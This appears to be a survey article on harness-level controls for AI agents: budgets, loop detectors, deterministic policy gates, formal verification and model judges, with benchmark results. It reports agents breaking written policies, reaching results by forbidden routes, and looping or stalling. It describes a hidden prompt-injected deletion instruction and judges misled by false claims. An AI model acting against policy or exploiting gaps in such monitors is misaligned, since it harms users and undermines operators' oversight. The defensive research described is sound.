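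| Ψ | conditions that end the contract | budget exhausted, time over, traveller withdraws |

The agent fulfils the contract when the total weight of the criteria it has met reaches a threshold. The threshold should be higher than the weight of cancellation alone. Otherwise, the contract would count as fulfilled after a cancellation even if the traveller had no ticket.

An agent can pass part of its budget to sub-agents under contracts of their own, as long as their shares don't add up to more than the parent's budget. The parent first holds back a reserve, typically 10–15%. It can then divide the rest equally, divide it in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each job, or let the sub-agents request amounts up to a cap. The proportional share of sub-agent j is

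bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σₖ ωₖ) · (B − B_reserve)

where ω is the estimated difficulty. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and difficulties of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first sub-agent finishes after 35,000, its unused 10,000 go back to the pool, which then holds 20,000 for sub-agents that need more.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract (50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, regular updates on the remaining budget) and once without (no token limit, at most six rounds).

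| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. Average use with a contract was far below the 50,000-token cap, so the cap is very unlikely to have caused most of the saving. The three-round limit and the budget updates more likely explain it, but the experiment changed all three together. The difference in solved problems (42 against 37) was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

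In a second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. Ye and Tan found no violation of the rule that the agents' shares must fit into the total budget. This was nearly guaranteed, because the harness checks the sum when it hands out the shares. But one agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. That excess of 16,000 alone would have used up a 15% reserve on the total of 100,000.

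Two smaller experiments tested tighter terms. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23% at similar quality, and one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it. On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate was 70% under an urgent contract with no extended reasoning and 86% under one with moderate reasoning. The time limits may explain part of this gap, since 26% of the urgent runs timed out. However, Ye and Tan give the two limits as 8 and 30 seconds in one version of their paper and 30 and 90 seconds in another.

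### Can the goal still be reached?

A step that passes the admission rule can still leave too little of the budget to reach the goal, just as the taxi would have left too little for the bag and the insurance. A program can test for this before the agent spends more, even when several routes lead to the goal.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, do this for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In their example, a company accepts a security report if it has a description and either a severity rating with a curator's review, or a reference to a published advisory with a working link. Each of these combinations is a route to the conclusion "accept". A route is live as long as none of its checks has failed. With b tool calls left, the program keeps only the conclusions that it can still reach:

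reachable = { c : some live route to c needs at most b more checks }

The program then directs the agent to the strongest of these. If the curator's review is missing and the agent has two calls left, the program directs it to the advisory and the link. With one call left, the agent can no longer reach "accept" and should settle for a weaker conclusion such as "has a description".

Khosravi and Huo tested this with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 480 tasks with 20 tool requests each. The score reflects the strongest justified conclusion the agent reports, and the records allowed an average of at most 59.2 out of 100. A program that only refused unjustified conclusions scored 30.1, because agents often stopped too early. Directing the agent to the open checks raised the score to 45.5, and having the program run the remaining checks raised it to the maximum of 59.2. The methods had the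 same number of tool requests but not the same number of tokens, so the gains may require extra computation.

An agent can fail to reach a goal even when its budget covers the shortest route there. In a small example, Khosravi and Huo's program has three calls, exactly enough for the shortest route to the strongest conclusion. It uses all three on that route, and the last check fails. A two-call route to the middle conclusion would have succeeded, but no calls remain, so the program reports the weakest one. It needs five calls to be sure of the middle conclusion. The shortest route is therefore useful for ruling a goal out, but it is a poor guide to how many calls an agent will need.

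The method also relies on routes that someone wrote down in advance, which an agent fixing a bug doesn't have. *BAGEN* (2026) instead asks the model partway through a run whether it can finish within the limit and, if so, to estimate a range for the tokens it still needs. A harness could use the answer as a warning, but the estimate would come from the same model whose token use the budget is meant to control.

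### Holding turns back for the finish

An agent that spends its last token on research may be unable to deliver the result. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that avoids this. It prepares sets of related protein sequences for AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, and improves them from one prediction to the next. At the end, it must name its best set.

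The agent has one budget of 600 model calls and another of 60 completed AlphaFold runs. Separate budgets make sense because a run produces 25 predicted structures and takes a very different amount of compute from a turn of text. Once the agent has used up its exploration turns, the harness disables analysis and new AlphaFold runs but allows up to two more turns, in which the agent can only write a pending summary and nominate a set. If the agent does neither in time, the run counts as unsuccessful.

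Disabling the other tools is essential because the agent could otherwise spend the reserve on one more experiment. The airline's harness could likewise restrict the last 3,000 tokens to booking a fare the agent has already found and writing to the traveller.

### Detecting loops

A budget eventually stops every loop, but a loop detector can stop one much earlier. The simplest detector compares tool calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a short fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments and keeps the last 20. Its developers added this after seeing agents repeatedly read the same nonexistent file, and they report that it catches such loops within three repetitions.

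Identical calls can be perfectly sensible, though. A coding agent runs the same test command after every edit, and a booking agent may check every minute whether a payment has cleared. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore also compares the results. With aₜ as the call at step t, oₜ as its result and κ as a function that removes differences in formatting, each step has the signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

and it is a repeat if the same signature occurred earlier. In one example, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches are repeats.

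A gate can't use the result of a call that hasn't run. It can, however, stop the next identical call if the previous two returned the same thing. A further test is whether anything has changed in the state, for example by comparing fingerprints of the files or of the reservation record. Each test makes its own errors:

| Test | Wrongly flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | running the tests again after an edit | the same search in slightly different words |
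| Same call and same result | a payment that is still pending | a loop whose results contain the current time |
| No change in the state for k steps | an agent reading 15 files before its first edit | two agents changing a price back and forth |

Combining the tests removes some of these errors. If a test suite fails with the same message after an edit, the call and the result are repeats, but the changed file shows that the agent tried something new. All three tests together would still raise a false alarm for the pending payment, so the developer has to exempt status checks or give them their own limit. A detector that warns first does less harm when it is wrong, since the agent can explain the repetition or try another approach.

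### What the numbers leave out

A budget tracks how much an agent consumes but doesn't measure its progress. Tokens spent recovering from a bad reference count the same as tokens spent on the fix. An agent that writes a different useless search each time will pass the loop detector and use up its budget without a single rejection. The budget can also stop a run one step before success, which may have happened in some of the problems that Ye and Tan's agents solved only without a contract.

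Stopping partway can also do damage. If the traveller's agent cancels R7K2 and the gate then rejects `book_flight` because too few tokens remain, she has no ticket, even though spending is within the limit. A coding agent stopped after renaming a function in three of seven files leaves a program that no longer runs. The harness can undo the renaming by restoring the old files, but it can't undo a cancellation. Zhang makes the same point about Agent libOS, where restoring a saved state does not reverse effects outside the system.

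The harness can avoid stopping halfway by reserving tokens for a whole group of steps before the first one runs. In the rule, u is then the sum of the bounds up to the next point where the run could safely end. If cancelling needs up to 2,000 tokens, booking up to 3,000 and one retry of the booking up to another 3,000, the gate allows the cancellation only when 8,000 tokens are available on top of F. Booking first is even safer because the traveller then has a ticket wherever the run stops, although she may briefly hold two.

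The harness also needs information linking the two calls. The schema for `cancel_reservation` includes nothing about a replacement ticket, and if a traveller only wants to cancel, stopping after the first call would be correct.

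## The case for writing domain rules into the check

A call can name a real reservation, match the schema, serve the traveller's goals and stay within the budget, and the airline may still forbid it. Suppose the airline accepts a cancellation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip and at least one of three further conditions holds: she booked within the last 24 hours, the fare is refundable, or she bought insurance. With h for the hours since booking, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

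allowed ⇔ ¬flown ∧ (h ≤ 24 ∨ refundable ∨ insured)

Reservation R7K2 is three weeks old, non-refundable and uninsured. A gate that contains this rule can look up four facts in the record, evaluate the formula and reject the call to cancel the reservation.

Supporters of such gates argue that these errors matter most because they are silent. The agent's instructions normally include the rule already, but without a gate, the model has to apply it correctly before every change to the database.

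### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues tested this idea on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation counts as a failure even if the agent reports success. The model gpt-4o-mini attempted each of 50 tasks five times with four gates and five times without them.

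The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% (74 of 250 runs) to 42.0% (105 runs), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a replication with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26.0% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 8.0% without gates.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

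The model, gpt-4o-mini, is old and weak by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Reddy and colleagues also ran the same gates with gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They did not replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected a call in 43 of the 250 runs with gpt-5.2, compared with 83 of 250 with gpt-4o-mini, so the stronger model seems to have broken the rules less often but still broke them.

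The cause of the gain is partly unclear. Each rejection came with a reason, which may have helped the agent as much as the block did. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked. That seems unlikely in one task, where the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation, because the model is misled about the facts rather than the rule. Across several settings with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the agent with gates solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, while no setup without gates solved it more than once in 16.

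### How good each rule was

Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate gates, four of which made up the tested set. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not make the rejected call. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed each gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Effect of removal |
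|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic-economy rules (not in the tested set) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |

The baggage gate stopped 40 legitimate updates and only two bad ones. A deterministic gate is no more accurate than its rule, and it repeats any mistake in that rule every time.

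Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. It is the only gate whose removal lowered success, but success fell by only 2 points, which is weak evidence that the gate accounts for almost all of a 12-point gain. The other gates may have stopped some of the same runs from going wrong, or the difference may be noise. The researchers also developed and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so even the 100% precision needs confirmation on new tasks.

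A correct rejection doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve the task. In task 39, the gate repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, but the agent didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

Two further tests show where such gates don't help. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already refuse a forbidden cancellation and return an error. When gates were added for eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate did block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. In the second test, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas never fired in 200 entries. The agents' errors there were mostly calls made in the wrong order or based on a wrong idea of the state, and bad calls usually returned an error anyway.

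If the developer can change the tool, the simplest place for a domain rule is inside it. A separate gate is more useful when another company owns the tool, or when the airline's staff also use it and are allowed to make exceptions that the agent isn't.

The positive result comes from one domain. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule, but found none. A company's gain would depend heavily on how often its customers ask for forbidden things. The gain was 30 points on eight airline tasks that the researchers selected because they involve such requests.

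### Attaching the rule to the call

A correct rule can still fail if the program tests it at the wrong point. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of enforcing the banking rule that an agent must verify the customer's identity before it changes anything.

The first design moves the agent through phases such as verification, planning and execution. Before the agent enters the execution phase, the program checks whether verification has succeeded and sends the agent back if it hasn't. The second design has no phases and attaches the condition to every tool that changes the database. The tests used DeepSeek-v4-Pro on 97 tasks, with the documents it needed already in the prompt.

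| Design | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Gate between phases | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on each call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The program estimates which phase the conversation is in, and if it gets the phase wrong, the agent can change the database without passing the check. The gate on the call doesn't depend on this estimate, and none of the agent's 467 attempts to write to the database ran before verification.

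The zero follows from the design, and the 4.3% amounts to only four tasks, so there was little to improve. The phase-based agent also had fewer tools in each phase, which may explain much of its poor success rate. Lim and colleagues tested the per-call gate only with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test, because without added structure it changed the database before verification in 41.7% of tasks. Written instructions in "skill files" reduced this to 15.6%, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 25.0% to 15.6%.

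### A small language for rules

Reddy and colleagues' gates are short Python programs, but a company with hundreds of rules may want a format that its compliance staff can read. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a call to a particular tool. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold for the rule to take effect. The enforcement is the action taken when they do. In the paper's example, the trigger is a call that transfers money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user to confirm.

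The airline's cancellation policy would look like this, with `!` for "not":

```text
rule @trip_already_begun
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    has_flown_segment
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end

rule @ticket_not_eligible
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !booked_within_24_hours
    !is_refundable
    !is_insured
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The policy needs two rules because a flown segment is enough to forbid the cancellation, while the other three conditions forbid it only when all three hold. The `llm_self_examine` enforcement shows the model which rule it broke and has it plan another action. AgentSpec can also end the task, run a fixed action or ask the user for approval. Asking the user suits the money transfer, but here it would let the traveller approve a breach of the airline's policy.

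Each condition, such as `is_refundable`, names a function that a programmer still has to write. The language makes the policy's structure readable, but an error inside a function is as hard to notice as before.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for a simulated household robot, a coding agent and a self-driving car. Without the rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With the rules it carried out none, but its success on safe instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests. The rules flagged 333 of them, and human reviewers then let 58 of those through as harmless. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average. Because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, these results show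 that the rule language can express such rules, but they are weaker evidence of protection against hazards that nobody has described.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87.3% of the risky code in new cases, but a rule to protect system files covered only the files named in the examples. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the car, o1 wrote a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only to the fast lane. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.6% as both the precision of o1's rules and the share of risky cases they stopped. That share is normally called recall, but they list recall as 71.0%, so it is unclear how many dangerous actions got through.

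### Rules that depend on one another

Policies often define one condition in terms of another. A gold member may get a free change, a free change may exclude a refund, and a refund may require the original payment method. A developer can state these rules as formulas and leave the combinations to a solver instead of writing a program for each one. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

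The check has four steps:

1. Before the agent goes into service, an expert translates the policy into formulas and lists, for each tool, the facts that the check needs.
2. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts those facts from the conversation and the call's arguments.
3. The program adds the facts to the formulas, together with the claim that the policy permits the call.
4. If all of this can be true at once, the call runs. If not, the gate rejects it and returns the smallest set of conditions that contradict one another, and the agent may try up to three times to find another plan.

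Translating the policy into formulas is the hard part. Winston and colleagues first asked a model to write the formulas directly, but its output contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. When they sent the solver's error messages back to the model for repair, the formulas ran but omitted many rules. A commercial tool from Amazon then produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the policy, according to a language model that graded them, but the result still let forbidden cancellations through.

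The mistake is easy to make. The tool had translated the 24-hour rule as

h ≤ 24 → allowed

which says that a recent booking may be cancelled, but nothing about older ones. For a booking that is 72 hours old, the solver has to decide whether "h = 72" and "allowed" can both be true. They can, because the formula doesn't apply when h is above 24, so the call runs. People read "you may cancel within 24 hours" as "only within 24 hours", and the formula has to state the "only":

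h ≤ 24 ↔ allowed

Now "h = 72" and "allowed" contradict each other, and the gate rejects the call. Winston and colleagues ran the benchmark, looked for forbidden calls that had passed, and fixed such errors by hand.

A missing fact causes the same problem as a missing "only". If neither the formulas nor the extracted facts specify whether the traveller has flown, the solver can assume that she hasn't. A stricter gate would test whether "not allowed" can be true and run the call only if it can't. It would reject the 72-hour cancellation even with the faulty formula, but it would also reject legitimate calls whenever a fact was missing.

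With GPT-4.1 on the same 50 airline tasks, the check reduced the share of the agent's database changes that were invalid from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall success improved only slightly. Much of the remaining error could come from step 2. A language model supplies Z3's facts, and if it copies a customer's false claim about the booking time, Z3 applies exact logic to a false fact. Reddy and colleagues' gates take the booking time from the database instead.

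### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules concern earlier calls. An airline may require the agent to confirm that the customer has not flown before it cancels, and the arguments of `cancel_reservation` don't show whether the agent did so. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as formulas over the trace. In words, the one for cancellations is:

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flown segment.

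A second type of formula traces where values come from. For instance, it requires that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent can't invent it. Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition on its result.

Soteria uses these formulas twice. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan as a state machine, which is a set of stages connected by tool calls. Conditions called guards determine which connection the agent may take. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, and then cancel if the result is 24 or less and refuse otherwise. A program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the contracts and rules and that no path gets stuck. The cancellation plan fails because it never checks whether the customer has flown. The model receives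 the error and can try again, up to eight times.

During the run, a monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks it if the longer trace would break a rule. The monitor is necessary because the agent may depart from the plan and because some plans remain unproven. Unlike the agent in task 39, an agent that is blocked sees the remaining steps of the plan, which give it a permitted way to continue.

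He and colleagues compared Soteria with other methods, including AgentSpec, on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. These are the results for two of the four models on the 50 airline tasks:

| Model and measure | No check | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini: solved | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini: solved without breaking a rule | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: solved | 64% | 62% | 88% |
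| Claude Opus 4.6: solved without breaking a rule | 52% | 56% | 88% |

Soteria's agents never broke a rule in any of the three benchmarks, but this was almost certain in advance because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while they audited the results. Two other results are better evidence. The share of tasks solved rose from 64% to 88%, which the benchmark measures independently of the formulas. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, also broke a rule in 18% of the airline tasks when nothing checked its calls.

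The monitor seems to contribute more than the proofs. With Gemini 3 Flash, proving the plans and building them from reusable parts raised the share of tasks solved without a violation from 32% to 38%. Adding the monitor raised it to 62%, while the total share of tasks solved, with or without a violation, stayed the same. The agent had been reaching the right result in forbidden ways, and when the monitor blocked it, it usually found a permitted way.

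Planning is expensive in a conversation because Soteria writes a new plan after every customer message. The cost per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from $0.32 to $0.80. Strict rules also reduced the number of solved tasks on the third benchmark, which consists of long tasks with files and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30.2% of these tasks without checks and 18.6% with Soteria, but only 11.6% of the unchecked runs both solved the task and followed the rules.

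### Requests that no plan can satisfy

Rules about what each tool needs can also reveal that a request is impossible. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) converts the list of tools into a planning problem of the kind STRIPS introduced. A tool's required arguments become its preconditions, and the values it returns become its effects. Developers can add domain rules, for example that sending a message requires the phone's mobile service to be on. A language model translates the request into goals, and a conventional search program looks for a sequence of calls that achieves them.

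While the agent carries out the plan, the runtime maintains three invariants:

- Every call's preconditions hold at the moment it runs.
- Every argument comes from the user's words, an earlier result or a default that the developer has set, either directly or through a fixed conversion.
- Every requested result counts as complete only if a separate successful call has produced it and passed verification.

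The second invariant would stop the invented code R7K7, but none of the invariants guarantees that a value belongs to the right record. The planner tracks whether a reservation code is available, but not whose reservation it is. A language model judges whether a completed call matched the request.

Suppose that `book_flight` requires a payment reference, the traveller has not given one, and no tool returns one. The search starts from the available values and explores every state that the tools could produce. If it exhausts these states without reaching the goal, it returns a certificate that no plan exists. The agent can immediately ask for the payment reference, before using most of its tokens on flight searches. If the search reaches its limit of 2,048 states first, it issues no certificate, because a plan might still exist.

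The certificate applies only to the tools as the developer has described them. If another tool returns the payment reference under the name `card_ref`, the program may fail to match it and wrongly report that the booking is impossible. Shrestha and colleagues have not measured how often the search issues a certificate, so the certificate's practical value is unknown.

Putting the rules in the prompt helped, but less than using the full system, on simulated phone tasks in which a tool works only under certain settings. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 out of 100 by itself, 79.6 with the rules added to its prompt as notes, and 98.4 with the full system. The notes therefore achieved about half of the improvement. The full system also plans the calls and verifies the results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking.

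### Who writes the rules

All these methods start from a policy that someone wrote in prose for human readers. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that such policies are ambiguous and hard to check for completeness. A clerk who finds a gap can ask a manager, but a gate applies its default, so the developer has to decide in advance what happens to a call that no rule covers. Allowing such calls lets through any that the policy should have forbidden, while rejecting them blocks legitimate calls that the policy's writers overlooked.

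Writing the formulas looks manageable, at least for a benchmark. In total, He and colleagues needed 24 formulas for the airline policy, 33 for the retail policy and 41 for the third benchmark, and each set took a few hours. A language model wrote the first draft. They then went through the policy clause by clause to confirm that at least one formula covered each rule about database changes, wherever the trace contained enough information to enforce it. But the airline policy in τ²-bench has only 1,242 words. A real airline has far more rules and changes them often, and someone has to update the formulas each time.

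Several projects try to automate more of this. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a method for turning policy documents into guard code before the agent is deployed and attaching the code to the relevant tools. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a small checking program for each rule, such as one that runs before `cancel_order` and checks where the refund will go. The model can also write a formal specification of the rule and a proof that the program matches it. The proof rules out mismatches between the specification and the program, but it can't reveal that the model misunderstood the policy, because both would contain the same misunderstanding. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates whole workflows from policies, warns that these workflows may copy mistakes from the source policy or add restrictions it doesn't contain, and recommends that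 the policy's owners review them.

Even a perfect translation leaves out rules that cannot be decided from the state. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current records, and exclude those that require interpreting the law, human judgment or resolving an ambiguity. Suppose the traveller's insurance covers cancellation only in case of illness. The reservation record shows that she is insured, but not whether she is ill. The formula at the start of this section treats every insured customer as eligible, so it would let a healthy one cancel.

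The airline can make part of this decidable by changing what it records. If a staff member examines her medical certificate and enters an approval, the gate only has to check that an approval exists for R7K2. Someone still has to judge the certificate, but the agent can no longer skip that step. This works well for rare and expensive decisions, but it is too slow for a rule such as "waive the change fee where appropriate", which may apply to hundreds of conversations a day. For that rule, the airline has to replace "where appropriate" with conditions it can record, or leave the decision to a person or a model judge.

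## The case for letting a model judge the action

A language model can at least attempt to apply a rule such as "waive the change fee where appropriate" or interpret a message such as "Cancel R7K2, but keep R7M4". An ordinary program can do neither, although it can confirm that both reservations belong to the traveller. Supporters of model judges argue that deciding whether an action serves the user's request requires understanding what the request means, and that schemas and hand-written conditions will never cover every case.

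Vendors of agent software often favor letting a model judge the action. Rubrik argues in *Governing AI in Real-time with AI* (2026) that static rules are no longer enough and that a company has to understand the intent behind an agent's actions. Rubrik sells such a judge but concedes that making one work in production is very difficult. Andi Gutmans, a vice-president at Google, describes the usual arrangement in Computer Weekly's *Google’s Andi Gutmans on the shift to agent-scale data management*. Just before an agent acts, a second agent checks whether the action makes sense. The second agent starts without the first one's context, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake that came from that context.

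### What a judge reads and returns

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, write their judge as

G(x, τ, a) → {allow, block}

where x is the user's request, τ is the run so far and a is the proposed action. Reddy and colleagues' gates take the database state as an input, but this function doesn't. A judge of this kind knows about the state only what the conversation contains.

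The harness puts these inputs into a prompt, the judge model writes a verdict, and a program reads it. As with any gate, the developer has to choose what happens if the check fails. If the verdict arrives late or the program can't read it, the action can either run (the gate "fails open") or stop (it "fails closed").

### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026 Google offered a preview of a judge for companies that run agents on its cloud. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the sequence:

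1. The agent's model responds with a proposed tool call.
2. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the response and sends it to the policy engine.
3. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the company's rules, which staff write in plain English.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response reaches the agent unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces the call with a denial and a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

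The judge receives the user's prompt, the conversation history, the rules, the list of tools and the proposed calls. By default, it checks the calls against the user's request, even if the company has written no rules.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent, which can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased earnings results may go only to company addresses. The judge model allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A permission system would have let it through, since the agent is allowed to delete drafts.

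The judge can also be misled about the facts. In another example from Google Cloud, a company forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that her vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval. It would presumably do the same if she had made the approval up. A customer could mislead the airline's judge in the same way by lying about when she booked, unless the agent had already retrieved her reservation into the conversation.

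Ordinary code can't easily replace a model judge for checking an action against the user's request. The case for a judge is weaker for written rules, because the judge needs exact conditions too. Google Cloud warns that a rule against servers that are "too expensive" will work badly, and recommends exact limits such as 72 hours or $50. A short program can test a $50 limit with less compute and never gets the comparison wrong. "Waive the change fee where appropriate" would also be too vague for this judge. Plain English rules do have a practical advantage, since compliance staff can change them without a programmer.

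AWS's AgentCore lets staff describe a rule in natural language. The rule is then converted into Cedar, a formal policy language, and a program enforces it deterministically. People can review the rule before it takes effect, but this approach only works for conditions that Cedar can express.

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that verdicts from the company's judge "may vary" on the same call because they come from a language model, Help Net Security reports. She recommends using the judge alongside other controls and starting in dry-run mode, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing.

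The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets `failOpen` to false, so calls should stop if the engine is unreachable. The engine doesn't support streamed responses, which an agent receives piece by piece while the model is still generating them, so a developer who forgets to turn streaming off may get no verdict.

### Judging whether the screen is ready

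A judge can also test preconditions that are hard for a program to look up. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn recurring desktop tasks into scripts. An agent performs a task once, a coding model converts the run into a script and improves it over several attempts, and later runs execute the script. The script takes little compute to run but can fail when the screen differs from what it was written to handle.

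Suppose a line of the program clicks on an email field, but a cookie banner is covering it. The click is lost, and every later step runs on a page that hasn't changed. The click works only if nothing covers the field, but that condition isn't written in the code, so a parser like StateMirror's could not extract it. A model that can read screenshots may notice the banner.

Before each action that changes something, the verifier of Suh and colleagues therefore gives a small vision-language model five things: the task, the line of code, an explanation of the step, the current screen and a list of the actions already completed. The model answers with one token, "yes" if the action should run now and "no" if it shouldn't. The program doesn't simply follow the answer. It takes the 20 most likely tokens and adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "no" (N) and "yes" (Y). Then

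p_no = N / (N + Y)

and it blocks the action if p_no reaches a threshold θ. With N = 0.60 and Y = 0.30, p_no is 0.67. At the threshold of 0.78 used in the tests, the action would run even though "no" was the likelier answer.

To choose θ, the developer first runs the verifier without letting it block anything. Any block it would have made in a successful run counts as a mistake. The developer then picks the lowest θ that keeps the share of successful runs with such a mistake below a chosen limit. Suh and colleagues accept some missed errors to reduce interruptions because they assume a separate safeguard asks for confirmation before irreversible actions such as payments. For similar reasons, the action runs if the model's output contains neither "yes" nor "no".

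The study tested two models as verifiers. To create actions that should be blocked, it started correct programs from altered screens, such as one with a window closed. This produced 24 actions.

| Verifier model | Correct runs it interrupted | Bad actions it let through | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | at most 8.4% | 17 of 24 | 1.5 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 | 1.6 s |

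Neither result is very good. The first model rarely interrupts a correct run but misses most of the bad actions. The second catches three-quarters of the bad actions but may interrupt up to a quarter of correct runs. Both models used the same threshold, θ, so the table doesn't show which is the better judge. A lower threshold might have made the first model behave much like the second.

The verifier also had help that it might lack elsewhere. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the actions originally came without a useful comment, so the explanation would have been no more than "press ctrl+q". That step looks destructive, but the program may be closing an application in order to edit its file. Suh and colleagues had another model add a comment explaining each step. They also extended the verifier's instructions to cover two types of error that it had missed on altered screens, so it may do worse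 on new kinds of screen.

### Judging whether an action is safe

Zhang and colleagues use a judge against a different danger, harmful requests from the user. They studied "skills", written instructions that an agent retrieves for tasks such as publishing a post or operating an appliance. Across five models and three benchmarks, adding ordinary skills raised success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone, but with skills it microwaved the phone.

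Their judge reviews every proposed tool call, and a block ends the run. These are the results for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B with skills, before and after they added the judge:

| Benchmark | Harmless tasks solved | Harmful requests with an unsafe action | Harmful requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household robot) | 70.3% → 67.6% | 86.7% → 44.0% | 52.7% → 28.7% |
| AgentHarm (online tools) | 79.0% → 71.9% | 30.7% → 6.9% | 13.9% → 2.0% |
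| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 60.0% → 52.3% | 66.2% → 20.0% | 55.4% → 3.1% |

The reductions are large, and the agent with the judge still solved more harmless tasks than it did with neither judge nor skills. But an unsafe action can run only if the judge allows it, so in 44% of the runs on household tasks, the judge approved at least one action that the benchmark counts as unsafe.

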